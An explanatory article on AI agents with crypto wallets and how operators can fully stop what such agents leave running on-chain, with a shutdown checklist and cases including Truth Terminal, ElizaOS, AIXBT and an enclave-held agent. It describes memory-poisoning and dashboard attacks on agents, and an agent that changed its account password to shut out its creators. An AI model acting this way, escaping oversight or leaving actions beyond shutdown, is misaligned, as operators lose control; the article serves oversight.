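# AI agents with crypto wallets, and how to stop the on-chain actions they have scheduled

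## Wallets, keys, contracts and what it means to shut an agent down

An AI agent with a crypto wallet is a program that calls an AI model, acts on the model's output and can send transactions on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Developers have been building such agents since 2024, mostly to trade, issue tokens or pay for online services. The program, or agent process, usually runs on an ordinary server, and the operator (the person or company running it) can end it like any other program. Ending it does not cancel what the agent has already arranged on the blockchain, because other people's computers hold and execute those arrangements.

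Suppose an operator gives a trading agent 4,000 dollars in a stablecoin (a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar) and asks it to build up a holding of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent pays the money into a program on the blockchain that buys 1,000 dollars of ether a week for four weeks. The first purchase goes through on a Monday. On Thursday the operator loses confidence in the agent and switches off its server. The following Monday, another 1,000 dollars of ether arrives in the wallet, because the on-chain program still holds the money and the instructions, and a stranger's software triggers the purchase to earn a small fee. The second purchase is a scheduled action, meaning one that the agent arranged earlier and that can happen later without any new decision by the agent.

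### Addresses, keys and gas

People hold crypto at an address, a string of characters that works like an account number. An ordinary address has a signing key, which is a very long secret number. Software computes the address from the key, but nobody can feasibly compute the key from the address. A wallet is the software or service that keeps the key and signs with it.

To move money, the wallet fills in a transaction with a recipient, an amount, a serial number and, if the recipient is a program, instructions for it. It then signs the transaction with the key. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the address can pay. They do not check who produced the signature, so they cannot distinguish between a person, a script and an AI agent that share one key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) treats the wallet as the most security-critical boundary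 in these systems because it is where a model's uncertain output becomes a binding authorisation. The network does not need the model to process a signed transaction, so switching off the agent's server will not cancel a transaction that has been sent but not yet processed.

An operator usually cannot reverse a transaction once the network has processed it, so stopping an agent can only affect transactions that have not yet been processed. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, contrast such transactions with bank transfers, which an institution can often halt or undo. One of their examples is an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 worth of tokens but sent $450,000 worth.

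Every transaction also has a fee, paid in ether on Ethereum, for the computation needed to execute it. That computation is measured in units of gas, and the fee is the number of units multiplied by the current price per unit. A plain transfer of ether takes 21,000 units, so at a price of 10 billionths of an ether per unit it costs 0.00021 ether. A call to a program takes more. An ordinary address with no ether cannot pay for its own transactions, but leaving an agent's address empty is a weak way to disable the agent, because anybody can send the address a little ether and several common arrangements let somebody else pay the fee.

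### Contracts, and why they need a caller

The program in the opening case was a smart contract, which is stored on a blockchain and runs when a transaction calls it. A contract has its own address and can hold its own money, but it has no signing key; its code alone determines what happens to the money. Marino and Juels stress that in most cases nobody, including the creator, can alter that code after deployment. But many developers write in an admin role, an address that the contract allows to pause, change or cancel it. Whether a contract has such a role matters to anyone trying to stop it, and two contracts that do the same job can differ in this.

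An agent's own wallet can be a key-controlled account or a smart-contract account. In a key-controlled account, the signing key has complete and permanent authority over the address. The operator cannot replace the key, so if a copy leaks, the only remedy is to move everything to a new address. In a smart-contract account, code determines which signatures count and for what. It can accept several owners, cap the agent's spending, or let a human owner remove the agent's key without changing the address or moving its contents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the plain private-key model a poor fit for autonomous agents. It recommends delegated authority with spending caps, time limits and emergency revocation, all enforced close to the wallet so that they hold even when the software directing the agent misbehaves.

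Since an upgrade in May 2025, a key-controlled address on Ethereum has also been able to adopt contract code, but the original key keeps its full authority. Spending limits on such an address therefore don't necessarily bind whoever holds that key.

On Ethereum and chains that follow its design, a contract cannot start itself. It runs only when somebody signs a transaction with a key and that transaction calls the contract, either directly or through other contracts. (A few other blockchains have built-in timers.) A weekly purchase is a rule in the code that once seven days have passed, the next valid call may trigger another purchase. Every scheduled action therefore needs somebody to make the call and somebody to pay the gas, but neither has to be the agent. Often the caller is a keeper, an outside party that sends the transaction when the contract's condition is met.

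This gives the operator two ways to stop a scheduled action, which the phrase "unstoppable code" tends to obscure. The action will not happen if nobody calls the contract, and it will fail if the contract lacks the money to carry it out. But if the contract accepts calls from anyone, another keeper can still trigger the action after the operator dismisses the first.

### How agents came to have wallets

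The American exchange Coinbase has done much to make wallets a standard part of AI agents. In November 2024 it released AgentKit, a set of tools that let developers give agents wallets and have them deploy contracts. Truth Terminal, an agent with a crypto wallet and a large online following, had made the idea famous shortly before. On 11 February 2026 Coinbase released Agentic Wallets, which, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, came with a cap on an agent's spending per session and controls on the size of single transactions.

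Coinbase for Agents, from June 2026, brought the same idea to people who don't write code. Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, describes how a customer connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to a separate agent account and sets spending limits. The agent can work from an isolated portfolio or from the customer's main balance. The customer can ask for a single recommendation, have the agent make a trade a day for a week, or give it a strategy to run on its own. The week of trades resembles the opening case, except that an exchange holds the account. Shutting down the assistant ends the plan if the assistant places each order on the day. If it has already placed standing orders, somebody has to cancel them at Coinbase, and a search of the blockchain won't find them.

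The products have kept coming. In November 2026 Base, a low-cost blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, added wallet access with which agents can receive, transfer and spend funds, as EconoTimes reported in *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base to Receive, Transfer and Spend Funds*. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions*, Coinbase described a further tool through which agents can check holdings, start transactions and send funds. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.)

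Most of the available usage figures concern x402, a payment standard that Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare incubated and that went live in May 2025. It is named after a long-dormant web status code, "402 Payment Required". *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describes how a payment works. The buyer's software requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas.

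The important feature for shutdown is that signing a payment and sending it are separate steps. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the payer who signs, the facilitator who broadcasts and the operator who may control many payers at once. Once an agent has signed an authorisation, a facilitator can submit it until it lapses or the payer cancels it, even if the agent's process has stopped and its gas balance is empty. This hardly matters for a payment of a few cents, but the same separation applies to larger signed orders.

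Grunow (2026) reports in *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, over 87 per cent of them worth ten cents or less. The median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that people now set up wallets to make x402 payments.

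It is unclear how much of this is the work of AI agents. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth a total of 44.1 million dollars, and checked whether the money left the sender's control. In 21 per cent of payments it demonstrably did not, because the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money went round a closed loop. A further 64 per cent passed between addresses with linked funding or similar signs of a connection. Some of those may be a custodian's internal bookkeeping, as the researchers acknowledge, but they are not evidence of independent customers. Only about 188,000 dollars demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name.

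Hodge started from a wider base of 52.7 million dollars across three blockchains, and removed about half of it by excluding self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with very few buyers. He judged that 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the remaining 25.6 million dollars looked like the work of agents, or very roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars. His test classifies an address as a script if it keeps paying the same price, so it will miss agents that do one job repeatedly. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of about 15.0 million dollars over 109.6 million transactions. The three studies cover different periods and chains and filter differently, so their totals are not directly comparable, but none of them supports treating the raw count as the number of active AI agents.

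Ling and colleagues put the gas for all 136.7 million payments at about 355,583 dollars, or a quarter of a cent each. On a chain like Base, gas fees alone are therefore unlikely to prevent an action that is still scheduled after an agent is shut down from being triggered.

The second is that nothing in a transaction shows that an agent made it. Registries help only a little, because registration is voluntary and the address that owns an identity can differ from the wallet that acts for it. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 agent identities in a public on-chain registry in August 2026. Of 605 wallets linked to a sample of these identities, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January, with an average of about 196 each. Anyone shutting down an agent has to start from the operator's records of its addresses, and should look up both the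 owner and the wallet if the agent is in the registry.

None of these figures measures how many agents have left contracts or permissions behind. The difficult cases are arrangements that are still open, since a completed x402 payment leaves nothing to stop.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Companies that sell wallets for agents often describe the result as an autonomous agent, one that can earn, spend and keep itself going. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this as a common misconception and traces it to two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning rather than merely following fixed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous when it keeps running despite attempts to tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which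 the survey calls execution autonomy.

According to the survey, present-day agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily any execution autonomy, since an administrator can turn off the servers they run on. A wallet adds automation by letting the agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, but it does not make the model more intelligent or the server harder to turn off. Allen and colleagues point out that this automation does not require a blockchain, since software can also operate conventional financial systems.

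Much of this is a design choice, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet shows. The wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay with ordinary bank cards, and *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026) describes a face or fingerprint check before every purchase. An agent that needs fresh approval each time has little opportunity to leave purchases pending when it is shut down. But OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits, and anyone shutting down an agent would then need to check for outstanding purchases there too.

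The survey is right about the agent process. For somebody carrying out a shutdown, though, its reassurance covers only part of the problem. Smart contracts are the survey's own example of programs that people call autonomous because they resist tampering and shutdown. An agent with a wallet can deploy such a contract, or put money into one. In the opening case the agent had no execution autonomy at all, and the operator stopped it at the first attempt, while the contract it had paid into carried on. The agent did not have to be clever or disobedient for this to happen. (How often agents will create such leftovers, and how dangerous that is, remains in dispute; Juels, who co-edited the survey, had earlier warned with Marino of new kinds of harm.)

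### What counts as shut down

Six things can keep an agent's affairs going, and a person stopping one has to check each of them.

| Check | What to find out | Settled when |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Is any copy of the agent process running, on any machine? | Every copy has ended and nothing will restart it |
| Key | Who, or what software, can still sign for the agent's addresses? | Only people the operator trusts can sign |
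| Standing permissions | Which authorisations did the agent give to others? | Each has expired, or somebody has revoked it |
| Contracts | Which contracts did the agent deploy, fund or instruct, and who holds the admin role? | None can still act on the agent's instructions |
| Triggers | Who would send the next transaction, and who would pay its gas? | No job remains in place, and a call from anyone else would achieve nothing |
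| Funds | What money can the leftover permissions and contracts still reach? | None of it |

A standing permission is an authorisation that stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it. The most common type is the token approval, which lets another address take tokens from the owner's address, up to a stated amount. A session key is a second, more limited key that can act for a smart-contract account. A delegation allows another address to act on the owner's behalf, and a signed order is a signed offer that somebody else can submit later. Unlike the weekly purchase, a permission may have no date attached, and even after a year unused it can take effect within a minute.

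The checks depend on one another. Revoking a token approval takes a transaction from the address that gave it, so the operator needs that address's key and has to secure it before wiping the server that holds it. Cancelling a plan in a contract or withdrawing the balance often requires the key too. The check on funds is the easiest to misread. Emptying a wallet makes a pending withdrawal fail, but a token approval stays in place and can be used again as soon as more of the same tokens arrive.

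An agent is fully shut down when its process has ended and no action it scheduled or standing permission it granted can still take effect. Past trades do not have to be reversed, and a contract's code may remain on the blockchain indefinitely as long as nothing the agent set up in it can still happen. The operator may keep the key and leave money in the wallet. If a second copy of the agent is still running on a forgotten server, the process has not ended, even if the first copy has stopped.

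By that standard, the operator in the opening case had completed one check out of six on the Thursday. The contract still held 3,000 dollars and three weeks of instructions, and outside callers still had good reason to return. To stop the remaining purchases, somebody had to cancel the plan and withdraw the money before Monday, and the contract would accept those commands only from the address that had set up the plan. If the operator had a copy of the signing key, this would take a few minutes. If the only copy had been on the server, it may have been lost with the server.

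## Who could sign for Truth Terminal, ElizaOS agents and Virtuals agents

An operator usually needs the signing key to cancel an agent's scheduled actions, so the first check is who can use that key. Public descriptions of an agent are a poor guide to this. Truth Terminal became famous as a bot with its own fortune, but its creator managed the wallet. With an obscure trading bot, only the software may be able to sign, because the operator let it generate the key on a rented server and never made a copy.

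Four questions cover most of what the person doing the shutdown needs to know:

- Who generated the key? Whoever ran the software that created it had the chance to copy it, and nobody can verify a later promise that no copy exists.
- Where is the key now? It may be in a settings file on the agent's server, on somebody's phone, with a wallet company, or inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
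- Who can export it? To export a key is to get the secret number itself out in readable form. Somebody who has done that can sign from any computer, indefinitely. Somebody who can only ask a wallet service to sign loses that ability once the service stops accepting the requests.
- Who can still sign once the agent process is off? An operator should want a list of names here, including former colleagues and contractors who had access to the server.

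A person who claims to hold a key can prove it by signing a fresh message, which costs no gas and moves no money. This doesn't prove that nobody else can sign. Watching the wallet can't prove that either, because a second keyholder may be waiting even if no money leaves for a month. If money does leave after the process has ended, either somebody else can sign or an earlier arrangement is still in effect.

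### Keys with the operator and keys with a wallet provider

In the simplest arrangement, the operator has the key and puts a copy where the agent process can read it. Nobody else can help if the operator loses the key, or block a payment signed with it.

With a custodial wallet, a company keeps the key and signs when the customer asks. Marino and Juels count custodial wallets, along with the exchanges where people turn crypto into ordinary money, among the few points where anyone can exert control over crypto. The agent process has no signing key, only a credential, such as a password or access token, which the company accepts as proof that a request comes from the customer. To stop the agent from signing, the operator logs in to the company's site and cancels the credential. This also stops any forgotten second copy of the process that uses the same credential, which switching off one server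 would not do.

This makes the operator dependent on the company, which could suspend the account or, in principle, sign without the operator. Some providers reduce that risk by splitting the key so that the company and the customer must both take part in signing. Either way, the operator should find out whether the provider allows key export and whether anyone has exported the key, because cancelling a credential doesn't disable a copied key.

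Other people cannot sign themselves but can get the agent to sign for them, for example by feeding it false information or logging in to its control panel. Ending the agent process normally stops them, but anyone with a copy of the key can still sign. Reports about crypto agents often confuse the two groups, as happened with the theft from the agent AIXBT, discussed below.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a bot that posts jokes and musings on the social network X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm, a reporter for The Information. Agnew writes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that Ayrey built the bot by further training the open-source Llama 70b model on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. The account began posting in June 2024.

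The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started chatting with the bot that summer. On 9 July 2024 he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. According to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, from the Argentine news site MDZ, the bot had first made up a bitcoin address, and money sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey then created a real wallet, gave the bot's system access to it and corrected the post.

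If that is right, Ayrey generated the key. But MDZ's account is second-hand and doesn't specify whether "access" to the wallet meant that the bot could spend the money or only read the balance. MDZ adds that the first expense was $1,000, paid to Ayrey for connecting the bot to an image-generation service. The bot could have initiated this payment, or Ayrey could have made it after the bot asked for it in text.

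Ayrey also screened the model's output. He confirmed the grant at the time and said that the bot's posts were its own but that he filtered its replies "to check for isms and infohazards", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. He told Agnew that he selects among branches of the model's output and steers it towards novelty. This is consistent with his later remark that Truth Terminal had written all its tweets itself, because the model wrote the posts even though Ayrey chose among them. His involvement makes the bot a weak example of a machine acting alone.

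An anonymous user created the token that made Truth Terminal rich, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), in October 2024 and sent a batch to the bot's wallet, index.vn reports. Another user on X encouraged the bot to discuss it, and the posts that followed coincided with a surge of buying. IQ.wiki puts the token's market value at more than 400 million dollars after the rally, and the bot's 1.93 million GOAT at more than 832,000 dollars. One widely shared post, which The Daily Dot reproduces, claimed that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin to help the AI "escape into the wild" and that the AI had then spawned a cryptocurrency worth 150 million dollars. Ayrey acknowledged that neither he nor Truth Terminal had created GOAT, according to Protos.

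Switching the bot off that autumn would have done nothing to GOAT, which other people had issued and were trading. Anyone trying to control the bot's funds would also have needed more than the bitcoin key, because most of the money was in GOAT. GOAT is on the Solana blockchain and a bitcoin address cannot hold it, so the gifts must have gone to a separate address with its own key, although one wallet program can manage both addresses.

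The best evidence on who could sign for Truth Terminal is a statement by Ayrey, reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He wrote that he managed the bot's wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and would leave its holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place. He also personally held 1.25 million GOAT that people had given him. He wrote that he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair. The statement is fairly strong evidence because the story of an independent AI millionaire was good for the project, and Ayrey contradicted it. Protos adds that he modified the bot's code and could terminate it at any moment.

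By January 2025 Ayrey was selling tokens. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports a private sale of 15 million units of Fartcoin, another joke token that admirers had donated. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey made the buyer promise the tokens would be "held responsibly". The rest of the Fartcoin moved to a new address, which on 23 January still held about 5.1 million units worth $7.4 million. (Vasileva writes 5.1 billion, but the price and total value show that she means million.) At that price the 15 million units would have been worth nearly $22 million, though the buyer may have paid less.

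Vasileva values the whole portfolio at 43 million dollars across more than 500 tokens. A single donated token, BORI, accounted for over 25 million dollars of that, and selling most of the holdings quickly would have crashed their prices. The sale is hard to reconcile with Ayrey's October promise unless a governance process was in place by then. Vasileva describes a council and a roadmap, and says Ayrey had decided to set up a foundation while lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill. Ayrey could therefore certainly sign in January 2025, but it is unclear whether he still needed anyone's agreement.

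MDZ later put the bot's earnings at 66 million dollars and claimed that it could not spend any of the money because the law did not recognize the bot. Despite this legal obstacle, the Fartcoin sale shows that a person with the key could spend the money.

Neither Vasileva nor MDZ establishes that a foundation or trust took over the wallet. Even if the wallet had been legally transferred, the person doing the shutdown couldn't be sure who can sign, because the previous holder could have kept a copy of the key. For a clean transfer, the new owner generates a new key and the old owner sends the assets to the new address. The Fartcoin moved to a new address in January 2025, but the move alone doesn't show who generated that address's key.

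The evidence up to that month suggests that Ayrey could still have signed for everything after the Truth Terminal process ended. That would have made a shutdown easier, because a known and reachable person could have revoked permissions and moved funds. Vasileva goes too far in generalising from this case that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. Some developers have since tried to build agents whose wallets no human controls, by generating the key inside an enclave.

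### ElizaOS: a key in the settings file

ElizaOS is an open-source framework, meaning ready-made code that developers use to build their own agents. Each operator runs a separate copy, so no one holds the keys to all of them. The documentation shows where the key will be if the operator followed the instructions.

Suppose a user types into a chat that the agent should send 0.1 ether to a certain address on the Base blockchain. ElizaOS's *Developer Guide* sets out the parts through which such a request passes. An "action" represents what the user wants, here a transfer. It relies on a template, a prepared prompt with which the AI model turns the sentence into the details that a transaction needs: the amount, the recipient and the chain. A part of the program called EVMService, which manages the wallet, then takes over and passes the transaction to the blockchain through a software library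 named Viem. (EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system for running contracts that Ethereum shares with many other chains.)

In this design, the model produces text and ordinary code signs the transactions, so the model doesn't need access to the key. But this offers little protection against a bad decision, because the code signs any valid transfer the model's output describes unless the operator has added a check before signing.

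According to ElizaOS, the wallet plugin, an add-on to the framework, lets an agent make transfers, swap tokens and move funds between chains, with support for more than 30 networks. The agent can also take part in governance, meaning votes on how a blockchain project is run, by creating, voting on, queuing and executing proposals. A proposal it has queued may still be executed after the agent is shut down, because many governance systems make an approved proposal wait for some days and then let anybody execute it.

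A single key gives the same address on every Ethereum-compatible chain. Emptying that address on Base leaves any assets it holds on Arbitrum or Polygon in place, so the operator has to repeat the check on each chain the agent used.

The plugin reads the private key from EVM_PRIVATE_KEY, a setting that ElizaOS marks as required. This setting is an environment variable, a value passed to a program when it starts. Operators commonly keep such values in a plain text file beside the program or in their hosting company's control panel. The matching setting for Solana is SOLANA_PRIVATE_KEY.

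One example configuration in the ElizaOS documentation loads the wallet plugin only if the operator has set the Ethereum key. Another package, plugin-wallet, enables itself when it finds a credential for the blockchain data company Alchemy, though ElizaOS still lists the private key as a requirement. The key settings are therefore a more reliable guide than a plugin's name to whether an unfamiliar ElizaOS agent could spend money.

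Who generated the key depends on how the operator set up the agent. In a setup guide updated in August 2026, the infrastructure company Quicknode asks readers to supply a wallet containing some ether and has them practise on Sepolia, a test network where ether has no value. An operator who used the same method with real money would have a key that was created in a phone or browser wallet and now exists in two places. According to ElizaOS, the framework can also import a key or generate a new wallet by itself. If it generates the wallet, the server may hold the only copy of the key.

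Wiping the server is fairly safe if the agent uses an imported key, because the operator has the original. However, everyone who has used the original wallet can also sign for the agent. If the key was generated instead, the operator has to copy it before wiping the server or risk losing access to the wallet.

When the operator stops the server, the wallet service stops too, because ElizaOS starts it inside the agent process, along with a timer that refreshes the wallet's data. The key still works, so any person or program that can read the file that stores it can sign from any machine. According to ElizaOS, one of the framework's functions can work out the agent's addresses from the stored keys without a running agent. During a shutdown, the operator can use it to find out which addresses to check without restarting the agent.

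Stopping the server stops the agent from signing, but anyone with a copy of the settings file, a backup of the server or the login to the hosting account can still sign. ElizaOS warns developers never to put private keys in a code repository or chat log, and to export secrets only in a trusted environment. The operator should therefore search for the key in repositories, chat logs and any untrusted environment where secrets were exported. If the key turns up, deleting it there is not enough, because somebody may have copied it already. The operator should first save a copy of the key offline, use it to revoke and withdraw whatever the agent left, and then send what remains to an address with a new key.

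An operator can choose instead to have the plugin derive its wallet key inside an enclave, and then most of these answers change.

People without the key can still influence an ElizaOS agent while it runs. The framework stores earlier conversations, which the agent uses to decide what to do. In 2025, Patlan and colleagues showed that outsiders could plant false memories in ElizaOS agents and so affect what the agents later did with money. These attackers depend on the agent process to sign, so the false memories have no effect once the process ends, even though they remain in the database.

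A malicious instruction planted in the agent's memory becomes dangerous again if the operator restarts the agent with the same database. An operator might do this during a shutdown because the agent already has the wallet connected and could, in theory, revoke its own approvals on request. Signing the revocations by hand takes longer but doesn't rely on a memory that somebody may have tampered with.

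### Virtuals: the agent's token and the agent's wallet

Virtuals Protocol is a platform where people launch AI agents together with tokens that anyone can buy. Its best-known agents include Luna, a virtual performer, and AIXBT, which comments on crypto markets. An agent's token is separate from the agent's money, and the two behave differently when the agent stops. News stories often treat them as one thing.

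The token is a smart contract that records who owns how many units. Thousands of people may hold and trade them. The benefits of holding a token vary. Holders of the AIXBT token, for instance, can use the AIXBT Terminal, a market-analysis tool. The agent's wallet is an address from which the agent, or somebody on its behalf, makes payments. Owning the token does not let anyone sign for the wallet, so even someone who bought every AIXBT token could not send the agent's ether.

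If the agent process ends, the token stays on the blockchain and people can still trade it. Its price may well collapse, because buyers were paying for an active agent, and holders lose any service the operator switches off with the agent. These trades are not scheduled actions of the agent, so continued trading doesn't mean the shutdown failed. The money in the wallet also stays there, under the control of whoever can sign.

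An agent's wallet and its token can be connected in ways that an operator should check. The wallet may hold some of the token. It may also have deposited tokens in a trading pool, a contract through which strangers buy and sell. The mix of tokens in the wallet's share of the pool then keeps changing as they trade, even after the agent has stopped. The wallet may also have an admin role over the token contract, which anyone with the wallet's key could use.

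The usual descriptions of Luna reveal little about who could sign for its wallet. Luna attracted more than a million followers on TikTok, and its wallet on Base paid rewards to the winners of a campaign that invited people to paint murals. Enthusiasts hailed this as the first time an AI had hired humans, and publicity for such agents routinely describes Luna as controlling its own wallet. This may mean that the model picked the winners and started the payments, but it doesn't establish who generated the key, which company or machine holds it, or whether a person at the project could have made the same payments without the model.

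An outsider can narrow this down a little by looking up the address of Luna's wallet on a block explorer, a public website that shows whether an address contains contract code. If the wallet is a smart-contract account, its code and stored settings might show which other addresses can sign. If it is a key-controlled account, only the people who run Luna could say who has the key. Anyone asked to confirm that Luna had been shut down would have to put the four questions to those people and request evidence beyond the statement that Luna controls the wallet.

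### The theft from AIXBT

More is public about AIXBT, which launched in late 2024, because somebody stole from it. Its operator, who posts as rxbt, said that at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 a hacker got into a secure dashboard for the agent and queued two malicious replies, which led to the loss of 55 ether from a "simulacrum wallet". Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* reproduces the post. AI Incident Database's *RXBT* gives the loss as 55.5 ether, or about 106,200 dollars, and describes the whole episode as alleged.

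Marino and Juels list the case among recent mishaps and call it a command injection attack that caused the agent to send the money. In such an attack, the attacker gets text into a system that treats it as a command. With an AI agent, most readers will picture a stranger writing a cunning public message that persuades the model to pay.

AIXBT's operator said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" but a "dashboard access hack" that left the agent's core systems untouched, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH after hacker gained* (2025). But according to the same article's summary, the operator thought the attacker reached the wallet "through malicious prompting". OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, combines the two versions, with the attacker gaining unauthorised dashboard access and then using malicious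 prompts to trigger the transfer.

The disagreement depends on what the attacker put in the queue. If the two entries were prompts, the model acted on them, and "command injection" is a reasonable label, although the attacker delivered the commands through the operator's private control panel. If they were finished replies, as the operator's wording suggests, the software may have published them as written. In that case, the attacker would have used the agent's account without the model deciding anything.

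The operator's version is more detailed, and the countermeasures fit it. The team moved to new servers, swapped keys and suspended access to the dashboard, as people do after a break-in. If someone had tricked the model, the natural response would have been to retrain it or filter its inputs. But the operator had a reason to prefer this explanation, since an agent that strangers can persuade to hand over its money is worth less than one whose owner's login was compromised. The Block left open whether the event was an exploit or a scam. There is no independent investigation to settle the question, but a failure of access control is the likelier explanation, so the case is weak evidence that anyone fooled the model.

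On either reading, somebody who got into the dashboard could spend about $100,000 without having the signing key. A list of who could sign for AIXBT would have left out everyone with a dashboard login if it named only keyholders. The operator could suspend the dashboard and replace keys, so people controlled the system around the wallet, however autonomous the agent was advertised to be.

It is less clear where the key was. The Block writes of a "simulation wallet", though it held real ether. Since two replies were enough to move the ether, the wallet may have belonged to a service that carries out instructions in an account's posts. In that case, a third party could have held the key, and anyone able to post as AIXBT could have moved the funds. This is an inference from the operator's wording, and the operator may have meant something else.

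"Swapped keys" is similarly vague. Nobody can replace the signing key of a key-controlled account, so the phrase must mean that the team either moved the funds to new addresses or changed other secrets, such as passwords and access tokens. Somebody checking the clean-up would want to know which, because any old addresses may still have token approvals in force, and followers may still send money to them.

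The operator should also check the queue. Entries waiting in a dashboard, like standing orders at an exchange, do not show up on the blockchain. If a separate program publishes the queue, entries may still go out even after the operator ends the process that runs the model. If the agent process publishes it, they may go out at the next restart. The operator should clear the queue and log out every user of the dashboard before restarting anything.

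### The answers side by side

The table applies the four questions to each case. The ElizaOS column describes the standard setup, with a key in the settings, but individual operators may have set up their agents differently.

| | Truth Terminal | ElizaOS agent, standard setup | Luna | AIXBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who generated the key? | Ayrey created the bitcoin wallet, according to MDZ; not established for the Solana address | The operator, in an existing wallet or with the framework's own wallet generator | Not established | Not established |
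| Where is the key? | Ayrey managed the wallet; exact location not established | In an environment variable, often in a file on the server, plus any original or backup | Not established | Not established; possibly with an outside service |
| Who can export it? | Presumably Ayrey; not established for anyone else | Anyone who can read the settings | Not established | Not established; the operator reported swapping keys |
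| Who can still sign when the process is off? | Ayrey, at least until January 2025 | Anyone with a copy of the key | Not established | Probably the operator; not established for a wallet provider |
| Who else could cause a payment while it ran? | Not established; Ayrey filtered the posts | Users whose requests the agent accepts, and attackers who plant false memories | Not established | Anyone with access to the dashboard |
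| Last known position | 43 million dollars in tokens in January 2025, with a foundation planned; later transfer not established | In use, with a setup guide updated in August 2026 | Present control of the wallet not established | New servers, swapped keys and a suspended dashboard in March 2025; present control not established |

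## Keys that only the agent's enclave can use

Developers who want to prove that no person controls an agent's money generate its signing key inside an enclave, where no person ever sees it. Once the agent's process is off, normally nobody can sign. Keeping the key in the enclave protects the wallet from a dishonest operator or a former colleague, but it also prevents the operator from signing the revocations and cancellations that a shutdown may need.

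### How an enclave makes and keeps a key

Intel, AMD and ARM all build processors with some version of an enclave, which even the machine's operating system cannot access. According to *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), Nvidia has extended enclaves to the graphics processors that run AI models.

When the agent's program first starts, it generates a random signing key inside the enclave. To keep the key across restarts, the program seals it, which means encrypting it with another secret that the hardware releases only to the same program, and saves it in a file. Anyone can copy the file, but only the same program on the same hardware can decrypt it. Some hosting services instead compute each agent's key from a master secret held in their own enclaves, so they can supply the key again if the same program starts on another machine.

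Outsiders then need evidence that this is what happened, which a procedure called remote attestation provides. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software in any way. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the resulting certificate, or quote, for Intel's version. The quote contains the hash, a record of whether the machine's firmware is up to date, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. It also has a field that the program fills in, for example with the public half of a new key. Anyone can compare the hash with that of the published software. If the two match, and the published software never releases the private key, no person should have it.

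Attestation helps an operator shut down an agent because it identifies the running code. If that code is public, the operator can read it to learn which commands the agent accepts and whether it will ever release the key.

An enclave does not keep the agent running. Allen and colleagues distinguish three properties that a secure computer may offer: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the program runs as written) and availability (the system stays up). Enclaves provide the first two. The owner of the machine can still switch it off, stop paying for it or cut its network connection. Blockchains are good at availability, and Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. So if the owner unplugs the machine that holds the agent's key, any contracts the agent deployed are still on a network that keeps running.

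Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can break the secrecy of some current enclaves. For this reason, Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, runs its own systems only with vetted cloud providers.

### The Nous Research and Flashbots experiment

Team members from Flashbots and the AI company Nous Research built an early public example, an agent called tee_hee_he. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the technical name for an enclave.) Phala, whose software ran the enclave, dates the launch to the afternoon of 29 October 2024 in *truth of AI Agent*. The agent posted on X every half hour and could send and receive ether.

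The wallet was easy to secure because the program could generate the key inside the enclave. The X account was harder because the program's human creators knew the password. The program logged in, changed the password to one it had generated itself, and closed the other ways into the account. It produced an attestation quote containing the account's name only after it had done this.

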